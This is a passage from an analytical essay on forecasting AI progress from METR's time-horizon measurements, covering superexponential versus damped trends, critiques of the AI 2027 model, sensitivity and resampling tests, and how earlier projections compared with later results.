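| 3% | 9.2 | 1.6 working years | 25.3 months | 85.3 months |
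| 4% | 6.9 | 3.7 working months | 31.6 months | never |
| 5% | 5.4 | 1.4 working months | 48.1 months | never |

Near the limit, tiny changes in the shrinkage rate matter. At 3.2% a month, the horizon takes about 140 months to reach a working year, and at 3.3% it never does. It would be hard to tell such rates apart from early measurements. After one year, the horizon would be 38 hours with 3% shrinkage and 30 hours with 5%, a much smaller gap than METR's usual factor-of-two error on a single model.

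Gardner and McKenzie tested damping on 1,001 series, mostly of company sales, industry sales, economic statistics and population figures. They fitted each series without its last 6 to 18 observations, then forecast the withheld values with and without damping. The average error one step ahead was 8.3% with damping and 8.7% with a straight line. Eighteen steps ahead, the errors were 21.7% and 24.8%. The median errors hardly differed for the first six steps, but beyond that they were also lower with damping.

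These results don't show that the time horizon will level off. The procedure chose φ separately for each series and damped mainly the erratic ones. In a smaller sample of 111 series, most of the yearly ones had strong trends. The procedure damped only about a fifth of those, and its forecasts were about as accurate as straight-line forecasts. When the trend was strong, the long-range forecasts of a rival system that damped every series fell well below the actual values. METR's trend has been strong, so the same procedure would probably choose a φ close to 1.

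The choice of scale also matters. Gardner and McKenzie mostly forecast quantities in their ordinary units, where a straight line adds the same amount each period. Steady doubling adds more hours each period than it did in the one before, which in those units corresponds to a φ above 1. They thought a φ above 1 was probably dangerous in an automatic forecasting system.

### Growth that speeds up

In the simplest form of superexponential growth, each doubling takes d times as long as the one before. If the first takes D months, the next takes D · d and the one after that D · d². N doublings then take

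T = D · (1 − d^N) / (1 − d)

and all doublings together take D / (1 − d). At that point the projected horizon is infinite. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5 with a first doubling of seven months.

| d | Wait for one working month | Wait for one working year | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.8 months | 59.9 months | unlimited |
| 0.95 | 31.5 months | 49.7 months | 140 months |
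| 0.92 | 29.7 months | 44.6 months | 87.5 months |
| 0.9 | 28.5 months | 41.6 months | 70 months |
| 0.85 | 25.9 months | 35.0 months | 46.7 months |

When d is close to 1, the effect of an error in d grows roughly with the square of the number of doublings, N, whereas the effect of an error in D grows only in proportion to N. Lowering d by 0.01 shortens the wait by roughly D · N · (N − 1) / 200 months. The reduction is 0.7 months for a working month, 2.3 months for a working year and nearly eight months for 125 working years, which is 15.5 doublings away.

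The drift is also hard to see while it is happening. The formula implies that the doubling time falls by 1 − d months each month. With d = 0.9, it falls by 1.2 months a year, from seven months to 5.8 after the first year. METR's interval for the doubling time of models released since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which is about 1.8 months wide and so larger than a year of drift.

### The argument for an infinite horizon

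The main argument for expecting d to be below 1, made by Kwa and colleagues in their 2025 paper, follows from the definition of the time horizon. If an AI could do everything that human experts can, with a success rate of at least 80% on tasks of every length, its 80% horizon would be infinite. Steady doubling never makes the horizon infinite, so if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

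The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies on this argument in its models. Its *Beyond The Last Horizon* adds that people handle long projects by dividing them into smaller ones, learning what they need and revising the plan. It argues that an AI that can do this for a year-long project needs few new skills for a longer one. Going from a horizon of one second to one day should therefore take more new skills than going from one year to 100,000 years, even though the horizon grows by a similar multiple in both cases.

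METR measures an AI's time horizon by how long tasks take people, so an infinite horizon requires an AI to match people on every task they can do, which is a finite ability. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that even a godlike AI would be a finite system, and that its horizon might grow from ten years to 10,000 but would always be finite. This objection would be persuasive if the horizon measured how difficult a task is in itself.

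Another objection is that mistakes accumulate. Suppose an AI has a small chance e of making a fatal error in each hour's worth of human work. Its success rate on a task of L hours is (1 − e)^L, which falls towards zero as L grows, and its 50% horizon is about 0.69/e hours. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, but the horizon stays finite unless the error rate reaches zero. The horizon grows exponentially for as long as developers can keep halving the error rate at a steady pace.

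The AI Futures Project's answer depends on AI recovering from its mistakes. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) considers programmers who work 100 times faster than normal, and so could make 100 attempts at a task in the time allowed. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and they could recognize a success, they would complete the task 87% of the time. Longer tasks also allow more time for checking. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether an AI can notice and repair its errors, and METR's past horizons don't resolve that question.

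Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that a third kind of growth is possible, which stays faster than exponential forever without reaching infinity on any date. Growth reaches infinity on a particular date only if the times between steps shrink quickly enough for their sum to be finite. Suppose the nth doubling takes 7/n months, so that successive doublings take 7, 3.5, 2.3 and 1.75 months, and so on. The horizon would reach a working year within 20 months, much sooner than with d = 0.9. But the sum of the doubling times grows without limit, so the horizon would never become infinite.

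Ord mainly considers AI that helps to build its successors. Each round of improvement takes time, and he finds that ability can approach infinity on a definite date only if the length of a round shrinks towards zero fast enough, which he thinks real training and development are very unlikely to allow. His result doesn't refute the argument from the definition, because an AI could still have an infinite horizon in METR's sense at some finite level of ability. But it does show that a shrinking doubling time alone doesn't establish a date for infinity.

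### When the acceleration would begin

Even if the argument is right, it only shows where the trend must end up. Horizons could keep doubling steadily for years and then rise sharply just before AI overtakes people on tasks of every length. The AI Futures Project considers this possible but expects the acceleration to be noticeable earlier.

When the acceleration starts can matter more than the value of d. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months until it reaches one working month, and d = 0.9 applies only from then on. The horizon then reaches one working year after 57 months, compared with 42 if the acceleration begins immediately and 60 if it never begins. The later start removes most of the time saved, but the horizon still becomes infinite, after 105 months instead of 70.

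Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, expects substantial acceleration to begin when horizons are between weeks and months long. He estimated how hard different increases in horizon would be, then looked at the value of d they implied. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks gave a d of about 0.93, but comparing one to four weeks with one to four years gave about 0.7, so no constant d matches both. The project tried other formulas, found none that was better and comparably simple, and settled on a median d of 0.92. Lifland describes his intuitions about difficulty as weak evidence, though substantial compared with what else is available.

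### The AI 2027 model and its critic

The project first used d in April 2025, in a model published with its scenario *AI 2027*. The model forecast when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", which could do any coding task the company's best engineer could, but much faster and more cheaply. One version extended METR's 80% horizon, assigning a 45% probability to superexponential growth (with d = 0.9) and a 10% probability to slowing growth.

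The project's d applies to effective compute, not to calendar time. Effective compute combines the amount of calculation used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms, like the product A · C in the model of Whitfill and colleagues. If one doubling of the horizon needs a certain number of tenfold increases in effective compute, the next needs d times as many. The time it takes is

increase needed / growth rate of effective compute

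If d is 0.92 but effective compute grows 8% more slowly with each doubling, the doubling time stays constant. If AI speeds up research, the doubling time can shrink even when d is 1. The model's "exponential" case was therefore not exponential in calendar time, and its authors later added a note saying so.

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique, arguing in part that the model gave too much weight to superexponential growth. The authors conceded that their reasoning had been underdeveloped, but on further thought they concluded that the weight should have been above 45%. They also agreed that the recent speed-up in METR's measurements was weak evidence for a shrinking doubling time, since it could be a blip or a new, faster exponential. They rely mainly on the arguments about infinite horizons and general skills.

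titotal also pointed out that the date of the infinite horizon does not depend on the starting level. The model began with a horizon of 15 minutes and a median doubling time of 4.5 months. With d = 0.9, and without any help from AI research, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds gives the same 45 months.

The reply was that a forecaster who lowers the starting level should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. If Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon were half the measured one, then with D = 7 months and d = 0.9, the first doubling would take 7/0.9 = 7.8 months, and every later milestone would come 7.8 months later. Halving the starting level without changing D would delay a working year by only 2.8 months and would not delay the infinite horizon at all. Lengthening the first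 doubling makes the projection coherent, but d remains as uncertain as before.

Another criticism was that the model fitted the past poorly when run backwards. Its developers attributed most of the misfit to a coding error in how AI speeds up research. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the program multiplied the pace of progress by 3.06 when it should have used 1.87. For earlier years, it implied that AI had slowed research down. Correcting the error greatly improved the superexponential curve's fit to past horizons and worsened the exponential curve's fit. The developers called the improvement partly luck because they had not tested the model this way before publishing it.

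The formula for d shows why the corrected curve fits past data. With d = 0.9, a doubling time of 4.5 months in early 2025 implies one of 11.7 months six years earlier. The average over those six years is 7.9 months, close to the seven that METR measured. This reasonable fit is weak support for the curve's projections, because other curves also fit the past data.

Separately, titotal found that the curve in the published chart of AI horizons did not come from the model. The authors agreed that this was a mistake but thought titotal overstated its importance. They had meant the curve to show each doubling taking 15% less time than the one before, a d of 0.85. Well after the critique, they found and apologized for another error. The program had applied the 15% reduction each time the horizon's logarithm doubled, meaning each time the horizon was squared, instead of each time it doubled.

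Correcting the research speed-up alone made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, plus a few of the forecasters' own, moved the horizon-based model's median with Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters regard such revisions as normal in a young field and think an imperfect model is better than intuition alone. That is a fair reason to build the model, but a median that moves by more than two years after debugging is a poor basis for a precise date.

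### How much depends on d in the later model

The project's next model, presented in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), focuses more on how AI changes the pace of research. Its first milestone is an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The model still uses METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires, so it needs a value for d.

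One user kept the default settings but raised d from 0.92 to 1, which delayed superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With settings chosen to produce a 2027 scenario, raising d from 0.85 to 1 delayed it from December 2027 to November 2034. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa wrote that changing d can move the arrival of the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data on d. One of the model's developers got 2035 with d = 1 and his own settings. Forecasters who reject superexponential growth and set d = 1 can therefore still get dates 15 years apart, depending on their other assumptions.

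Model complexity adds to the difficulty. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and offers an alternative with eight. It describes the larger model as extremely sensitive to the time horizon, more so than its author would endorse.

By August 2026 the project itself had moved away from extrapolating the time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists the disagreement over superexponential growth among the method's "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, which is also a problem for the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

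Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus one must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Setting d at 0.9 would shorten the wait by only three months. With the same doubling time and a starting horizon of 320 minutes, it would shorten the wait for a horizon of 125 working years by 37 months.

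The new method is less sensitive to d because the target is closer, but the starting level is much harder to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible uplift today, while an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. With the other estimates unchanged, reaching the target takes 44 months from an uplift of 1.04 and 13 months from 4.

The AI Futures Project found it encouraging that estimates based on horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates for the automated coder. The agreement is weaker evidence because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge that they may have been biased towards their existing views.

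Their forecasts changed again in November, after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The change had little to do with d. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, put the chance of that happening somewhat below 50% and warned that small differences in acceleration can change such dates dramatically.

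### Different curves through the same measurements

titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's early data, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the past almost equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other had reached only a few months by then. The authors of *AI 2027* agreed that many different lines fit the data.

The four trend shapes that Moss fitted to the TH1.1 data also match the past about equally well. One is a straight line in AI ability, which means the horizon doubles at a steady rate. A quadratic curve accelerates, a power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve levels off. The table gives the average projected date for a 50% success rate, with 95% intervals.

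| Curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

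If the saturating curve is excluded, the choice of curve moves the one-month date by ten months and the 125-year date by 31 months. The intervals are too narrow even for a single curve, because Moss had to treat the human working times as exact. Each interval also depends on its curve being correct. A forecaster who reports only the straight-line interval for the 125-year date, which is just over two years wide, leaves out the possibility that the horizon never reaches 125 years.

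The projected dates differ more when the required success rate is higher. For 80% success on a randomly chosen month-long task, the average date is January 2029 with the quadratic curve and October 2030 with the straight line, a gap of 21 months.

Kwa replied that METR's data go back to 2019 and that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit the whole period best. Moss then added the older models, but the four curves still fitted about equally well. The power-law fit to the TH1.1 data weakly suggested acceleration and did not support slowing growth, though it can't rule out a later leveling-off like that in the saturating curve.

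Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, as the simple model does when d is below 1. This kind of analysis starts with an assumed range for the date, then narrows or shifts that range to fit the data. METR's measurements barely changed the range.

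## How forecasters test a projection before relying on it

Past measurements fit several curves, break dates and later growth rates, so a forecaster needs to know how much a conclusion depends on the ones chosen. Sensitivity analysis measures this by changing the forecast's assumptions and seeing how much the conclusion changes. The simplest tests change one number by hand. Stronger tests change all the assumptions at once, or compare the forecast with data that wasn't used to make it.

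### One assumption at a time

The forecaster sets up a base case, changes one input, notes the new projected date, and restores the input before changing the next. The size of each shift in the date shows which inputs matter near the base case.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) applies this test to the curve used to calculate a horizon from passes and fails. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% but raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. At 130.8 days per doubling, these changes delay every 50% target by up to 81 days and bring every 80% target forward by up to 131 days, so the direction of the error depends on which success rate the forecaster cares about.

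Kwa and colleagues tested more of these changes. They used only the fastest human time for each task, then only the slowest, dropped a group of eight-hour machine-learning tasks, and dated models by estimated training date instead of release. The results changed little in most cases, but giving partial credit raised the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from about one hour to nearly two. Kwa and colleagues think partial credit overstates recent horizons, because an average score of one half is easier to reach than human-level work half of the time. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) adds that other conventions for human working times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25, equivalent to about six weeks of growth at the same doubling time.

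Forecasters who change one input at a time can miss an input that matters only when another changes too. Suppose a projection starts from the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 and doubles every 3.5 months until the trend breaks after 18 months. It reaches a working month just before the break, so changing the later doubling time from seven months to 14 has no effect on that date. If the break comes after 12 months instead, the same change delays the date by 10.8 months.

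### A grid of doubling time against break date

Varying two inputs together in a grid reveals this kind of interaction. The next grid projects when Claude Opus 4.5's trend reaches a horizon of one working year, using the two-rate formula with seven-month doublings after the break. Three of the initial doubling times come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026): 88.6 days, 130.8 days, and 161 days, the upper limit of the interval around 130.8. The fourth is METR's November 2026 estimate of 3.6 months. The break dates draw on the LessWrong essay *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, which predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, and on the fact that 2026 is nearly over. Waits are in months from November 2025.

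| Doubling time before the break | Break at the end of 2026 | Break in mid-2027 | Break at the end of 2027 | No break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months | 41.5 | 33.0 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| 3.6 months | 47.6 | 41.9 | 36.2 | 30.8 |
| 4.3 months | 51.7 | 47.9 | 44.2 | 36.8 |
| 5.3 months | 55.7 | 53.8 | 51.8 | 45.3 |

The waits range from about two years to more than four and a half, but along the diagonal from top left to bottom right they vary only from 41.5 to 45.3 months. A very fast trend that ends now and a slower one that never ends lead to nearly the same date. Two forecasters can therefore agree on when a working-year horizon will arrive while disagreeing about how capability will grow before then.

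A grid doesn't show how likely each cell is, so its corners look as important as its center. It also holds everything else fixed, including the seven-month doubling time after the break.

### Resampling the data

Resampling estimates how much a projection would change if chance had produced slightly different data. Kwa and colleagues used it to test their projection of when the 50% horizon will reach one month. For each source of uncertainty, they altered their data at random 10,000 times and projected the date again each time.

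| Source of uncertainty | What changed in each repetition |
|---|---|
| Tasks | A new random sample of the tasks |
| Runs | A new random sample of the models' attempts |
| Models | A new random sample of the models in the trend |
| Weighting and regularization | One of ten combinations of settings, with or without less weight for large families of similar tasks, and with a regularization strength between 0.01 and 0.2 |
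| Human times | Every task length multiplied by a random factor, based on the observed spread of human times |
| Recent trend only | The trend fitted to the models of 2024–2025 |

The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030 (the paper's introduction gives mid-2031 as the end). Using only the 2024–2025 models made the estimate earlier, with half of the probability in 2027 or even late 2026. Kwa and colleagues have little confidence in this earlier date because it is based on only seven frontier models.

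Resampling tasks has an advantage over giving each model its own random error because it preserves the errors that models share, which largely cancel when the slope is calculated. Suppose the horizons of two models can each be wrong by one doubling. The gap between them can then be wrong by 1.4 doublings if the errors are independent, but by only 0.6 if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, a figure chosen for illustration. The original GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are 6.5 doublings apart, so the error in the doubling time would be 22% in the first case and 10% in the second.

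The test of human times has the opposite weakness. It gives each task an independent error, and these largely average out over many tasks, unlike an error shared by many long tasks. METR may introduce a shared error by timing only successful attempts, since people often fail the longer tasks more than half the time.

### Why a narrow interval says nothing about a break

Kwa and colleagues warn that their chart leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about real-world validity, which are "responsible for the majority of our uncertainty". The two-year interval therefore covers less than half of their uncertainty.

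Resampling can't include a future break because every sample comes from models that already exist and the procedure extends each fitted trend at a constant rate. If METR had unlimited tasks and attempts and the models lay exactly on a line, the interval would shrink to nothing, but the chance that growth slows next year would not change. In the grid's third row, an unbroken trend with a 4.3-month doubling time reaches a working year after 36.8 months. If growth slowed to 14-month doublings at the end of 2027, it would take 63 months, and resampling the data up to 2025 would not have produced that date.

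The doubts about validity concern the tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback, limited resources and a changing environment. The tasks averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. They estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. For tasks of the same length, each extra point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. But between 2023 and 2025, success rates rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones.

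If messy work only shortens the horizon by a constant factor, it delays every target by the same amount. If it also slows the horizon's growth, the delay is longer for more distant targets. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that growth is slower, and reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months is a short period, and one company's work is a different mix of tasks from METR's. But this evidence bears directly on whether growth is slower on real work, which resampling METR's tasks can't show.

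### Simulating all the inputs together

In a simulation, the forecaster gives every input a probability distribution, draws a value for each, computes the arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times. Unlike resampling, a simulation can include a trend break, because the forecaster supplies its date and size. But the result only reflects the forecaster's assumptions, and more draws don't make those assumptions more accurate.

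How inputs vary together can matter as much as their ranges. If the grid's four doubling times and four break dates are independent, every cell is possible and the waits run from 24.8 to 55.7 months. But if rapid growth comes from spending a growing share of the budget on reinforcement learning, faster growth should exhaust that source sooner and bring an earlier break. Pairing the fastest growth with the earliest break, the second fastest with the second earliest, and so on, leaves a range of less than four months. The opposite pairing, in which the same favorable conditions produce both fast growth and a late break, restores the full range. All three simulations use the same values for each input.

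A link between errors in the starting level and the doubling time widens the range instead. If METR overestimates the newest model's horizon, the projection starts too high and its slope is probably too steep, and both errors make the projected date too early. The slow ends of METR's two intervals are a starting level of 170 minutes and a doubling time of 161 days. Together, they delay the projected arrival of a working-year horizon by 405 days. If the errors were independent, the comparable delay would be about 284 days.

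To estimate how fast algorithms improve, Whitfill and colleagues paired 10,000 resamples of METR's data with random draws for γ, the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. Their central estimate was 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about twofold to 37-fold. The upper end is so high because the calculation divides by γ, so draws with a small γ imply very rapid progress. Projected arrival dates can be similarly extreme when growth could be very slow, because calculating them involves dividing by the growth rate.

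### What averaging does

A simulation produces thousands of answers, and how a forecaster summarizes them can change the conclusion. Suppose doubling times of 3.5 and seven months are equally likely. After 28 months, the horizon has doubled either eight times or four times, so it has grown 256-fold or 16-fold. The mean of those two results is 136-fold. Using the average doubling time, 5.25 months, gives 40-fold growth, and using the average number of doublings, six, gives 64-fold.

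The mean is so high because the fast case contributes 94% of it, even though the two cases are equally likely, and that share grows with time. Each case has a constant doubling time, so it plots as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The mean of their values curves upwards, with a doubling time that starts at about 4.7 months and falls towards 3.5. A reader who sees only the mean could mistake uncertainty about which case is right for superexponential growth.

 

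Averaging arrival times gives a different answer from averaging levels. The two cases reach a 256-fold increase after 28 and 56 months, so the mean arrival time is 42 months, exactly what the average doubling time gives. But the mean level passes 256-fold after 31 months. A forecaster could therefore correctly report, for the same two cases, that the expected horizon reaches the target in 31 months and that the expected wait is 42 months.

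Medians avoid this conflict. If the doubling time is equally likely to be anywhere from 3.5 to seven months, its median is 5.25 months. The median growth after 28 months is then 40-fold, and the median wait for a 256-fold increase is 42 months. Half of the draws fall on each side of the median whether the forecaster plots growth or waiting time. A median still needs a range beside it, because growth after 28 months could be anywhere from 16-fold to 256-fold.

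### Slow growth and the long late tail

The wait for a target is the number of doublings remaining divided by the number of doublings per year, so if that rate may be close to zero, some possible waits are extremely long. Suppose every growth rate from zero to two doublings a year is equally likely. A working-year horizon, 8.55 doublings away, then takes at least 4.3 years to reach, with a median wait of 8.55 years. There is a 43% chance of waiting more than a decade and a 4.3% chance of waiting more than a century. The chance of exceeding a long wait falls only tenfold when the wait grows tenfold, which is slow enough to make the mean infinite. If the forecaster rules out rates below half a doubling a year, the mean is 7.9 years and the longest possible wait is 17.1 years. The mean depends almost entirely on how the forecaster treats rates near zero, and data can do little to settle that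 choice.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove a result of this kind for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI research and progress speeds up without limit. In their model, improvements arrive at random, and better software brings the next one sooner. The outcome depends on r, which compares how much extra research labor helps with how fast new ideas become harder to find. If r is above 1, capability becomes infinite at a finite time. Otherwise it never does. When the improvements are very small, the wait is

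T = 1 / (g · β · (r − 1))

where g is the current growth rate and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. As r approaches 1 from above, T grows without limit.

Li and colleagues set g to match a doubling time of 4.5 months and β to 1.01. For r, they chose a log-normal distribution that matches another study's 90% interval, 0.727 to 2.094, which gives a 74.3% probability that r exceeds 1. When r exceeds 1, the median wait for the explosion is 17.3 months, but 15% of waits exceed five years and 7.4% exceed ten. The mean wait is infinite, even though the explosion is certain in all of these cases.

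The long tail comes from not knowing r. If r is fixed at 1.386 and each improvement doubles capability, the timing is still random, but 90% of the waits lie between 9.7 and 31.9 months, and much longer ones are exponentially rare.

The result requires a known current growth rate and a distribution that gives real weight to values of r just above 1. The model also assumes that improvements are independent and never make the software worse, that r is constant, and that compute and data impose no limits. In a related model without randomness, any fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it prevents the explosion. Li and colleagues present their numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

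The 17.3-month figure also leaves out the 25.7% of cases in which the explosion never happens. Counting those as infinite waits raises the median to a little over 27 months. A forecaster should therefore report the median, a range, and the share of cases in which the event never happens, and say whether the median includes those cases. The same applies to the four curves in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. The post gives a mean date of about April 2031 for reaching a 125-year horizon at 80% success, assuming equal weight on two accelerating curves. Putting any weight on the saturating curve would make the mean useless, because that curve almost never reaches the horizon.

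### Predicting data that the fit has not seen

A forecaster can also fit the trend to some of the models and use it to predict the results of the others. This is a harder test because the predictions can turn out to be wrong.

Kwa and colleagues tested their trend on older models. Their early work covered only models from 2023 and 2024, whose horizons doubled about every six months, or about every three months for the 2024 models alone. They judged these trends too fragile to extrapolate, so they wrote 66 very short tasks that could measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. They wrote the tasks before seeing how any AI did on them, which kept them from choosing tasks that fitted the trend. Without the short tasks, the 2023–2025 models gave a doubling time of 172 days, compared with 207 days for the whole period, a difference within the margin of error. Over the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4,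 the horizon would grow 2.8 times as much at the faster rate as at the slower one.

A forward test of the running example predicts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 from two earlier models. On the TH1.1 tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and o3, released in April 2025, had one of 121 minutes. A line through the two has a doubling time of 150 days and predicts 339 minutes for the release date of Claude Opus 4.5. METR measured 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. Starting from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 instead gives a doubling time of 104 days and a prediction of 532 minutes, which is also inside the interval. The test therefore can't separate the two trends, although they reach a horizon of one working year 13 months apart.

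The test also covers only seven months. A projection that is accurate seven months ahead may not be accurate 37 months ahead, so a forecaster should hold back enough data to test it as far ahead as they need to project. For distant target dates, the record is too short for many such tests.

The choice of which data to leave out of the fit matters just as much. METR compared its success curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, and Moss compared trend shapes by how well they predicted individual left-out results. These tests show whether a method can predict similar results from the same period, but not which trend will continue. Moss's four curves predicted the left-out results almost equally well.

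Li and colleagues calculate how long even an ideal observer would need to tell accelerating progress from steady progress. The observer knows the initial rate and the exact size of the acceleration, sees every improvement, and accepts a 5% risk of error. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs nine of them, which take 17.3 months on average and leave an average of 1.7 months before the explosion. If each adds only 1%, the observer needs 130, but these take only 6.6 months and leave ten months. METR's trend consists of a few large improvements, so an observer would take longer to detect a change in it than in a trend made of frequent small ones.

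### What a claim requires

A forecaster can test a claim by calculating the doubling time it requires, which is the time available divided by the number of doublings remaining. Naam describes influential forecasts that by 2027 AI will complete tasks that take people years. If that means 4,000-hour tasks by the end of 2027, Claude Opus 4.5 was 9.55 doublings away with 25 months left, which requires a doubling every 2.6 months. METR's November estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months, at which rate AI would reach 4,000 hours in autumn 2028.

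The same question works for a break. Suppose someone expects a working-year horizon by the end of 2028 but also expects growth to slow from 3.6-month to seven-month doublings. Rearranging the two-rate formula gives

B = (D₂ · N − T) / (D₂/D₁ − 1)

or about 24 months. The fast phase then has to last until late 2027. Anyone who expects it to end sooner should also expect a later date.

Forecasters can run this test without a probability distribution, and it quickly exposes claims that contradict each other. It can't show that a claim is true, because the doubling time the claim requires may not occur even if it falls within the range of past estimates.

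### A worked test

Suppose an institute wants to test AI systems on tasks that take people a working year. Building the tasks takes two years, partly because timing a person on one of them takes a year. The institute can start now, in December 2026, or wait a year and be ready at the end of 2029.

Waiting is safe if the 50% horizon doesn't reach 2,000 hours until after the end of 2029, which is 49 months after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. The projection only has to show whether the horizon reaches 2,000 hours before or after that date. If the institute cared about 80% success instead, the target would be 2.3 doublings farther away.

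The grid has four doubling times and four break dates, counting "no break" as one of them. The doubling time after the break can be set to seven months, the historical rate, or 14 months, a sharper slowdown. A reader with a view about future spending can replace these guesses by using a public web app from Whitfill and colleagues, which converts a path of future compute, entered as an amount of calculation or in 2025 dollars, into a path for the time horizon. The app assumes their rule that the horizon's growth is proportional to the growth of compute, so trying different paths shows the effect of different spending plans but doesn't test the rule.

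The base case assumes 3.6-month doublings until mid-2027 and seven-month doublings afterwards. Under these assumptions, arrival takes 41.9 months, so the institute should start now. The next table shows how far each input must change on its own to alter that answer.

| Input | Base case | Value at which waiting becomes safe | Within the chosen range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time before the break | 3.6 months | 4.5 months | Yes |
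| Doubling time after the break | 7 months | 9.2 months | Yes |
| Break date | Mid-2027 | Early November 2026 | No |
| Starting level | 320 minutes | 158 minutes | No, METR's lower limit is 170 |

Four doubling times, four break dates and two later rates make 32 combinations. The horizon arrives before the end of 2029 in 19 of them, or 59%. The median wait is 47 months, with a range of 25 to 98. If all 32 are equally likely, starting now is worthwhile when the harm from being caught without the tests would be more than 1.7 times the burden of the year's head start.

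The combinations show that the break date makes more difference than any other input, although changing it alone in the table did not seem to alter the decision. The horizon arrives in time in all eight combinations with no break, but in only two of the eight with a break at the end of 2026. Leaving out the no-break cases lowers the share of all combinations in which the horizon arrives in time from 59% to 46%, so the answer depends heavily on the possibility of no break, whose probability nobody can measure.

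The most useful new data would show whether fast growth continues through 2027. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would be about 540 hours in November 2027. If the doubling time lengthens to seven months at the end of 2026, it would be about 190 hours. These projections differ by a factor of 2.8, and METR's usual error on a single model is a factor of two, so distinguishing between them would require measuring several models. The tasks would also have to be long enough to measure those models, or the uncertainty intervals would be as wide as the one Lee described for Claude Opus 4.6.

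Developers' unreleased models could provide evidence sooner. Infobae reports that Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model put the company's acceleration at 1.7-fold, and that METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. Forecasters can't measure the rate after a break from any model until the break has happened. Until then, the best evidence is how fast developers' compute is growing.

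Public results will probably not settle the break date before the year of waiting ends at the end of 2027. The institute could begin with the human timings, which take longest, and delay the rest of the spending until the first 2027 results arrive.

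## How earlier projections turned out

Several dated projections of the time horizon can now be compared with later measurements. Nearly all were too low, mostly because forecasters gave too much weight to the slower growth of earlier years. The best contrary evidence comes from AI companies' own research, where AI completes much shorter tasks than the trend lines suggest.

### Three trends from one starting point

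Extrapolating from the release of Claude Opus 4.5 with METR's three doubling times gave horizons of about 19, 37 and 93 hours for November 2026. The task set behind those estimates cannot reliably measure horizons that long, so the comparison must use models from earlier in the year. Lee puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, twice the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. The table compares these figures with each trend's projection for the model's release date.

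| Model | Projected at 196.5 days | Projected at 130.8 days | Projected at 88.6 days | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.7 hours | 5.8 hours | 6.1 hours | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 7 hours | 8 hours | 9.5 hours | 12 hours (5.3–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 9 hours | 11 hours | 15 hours | about 16 hours |

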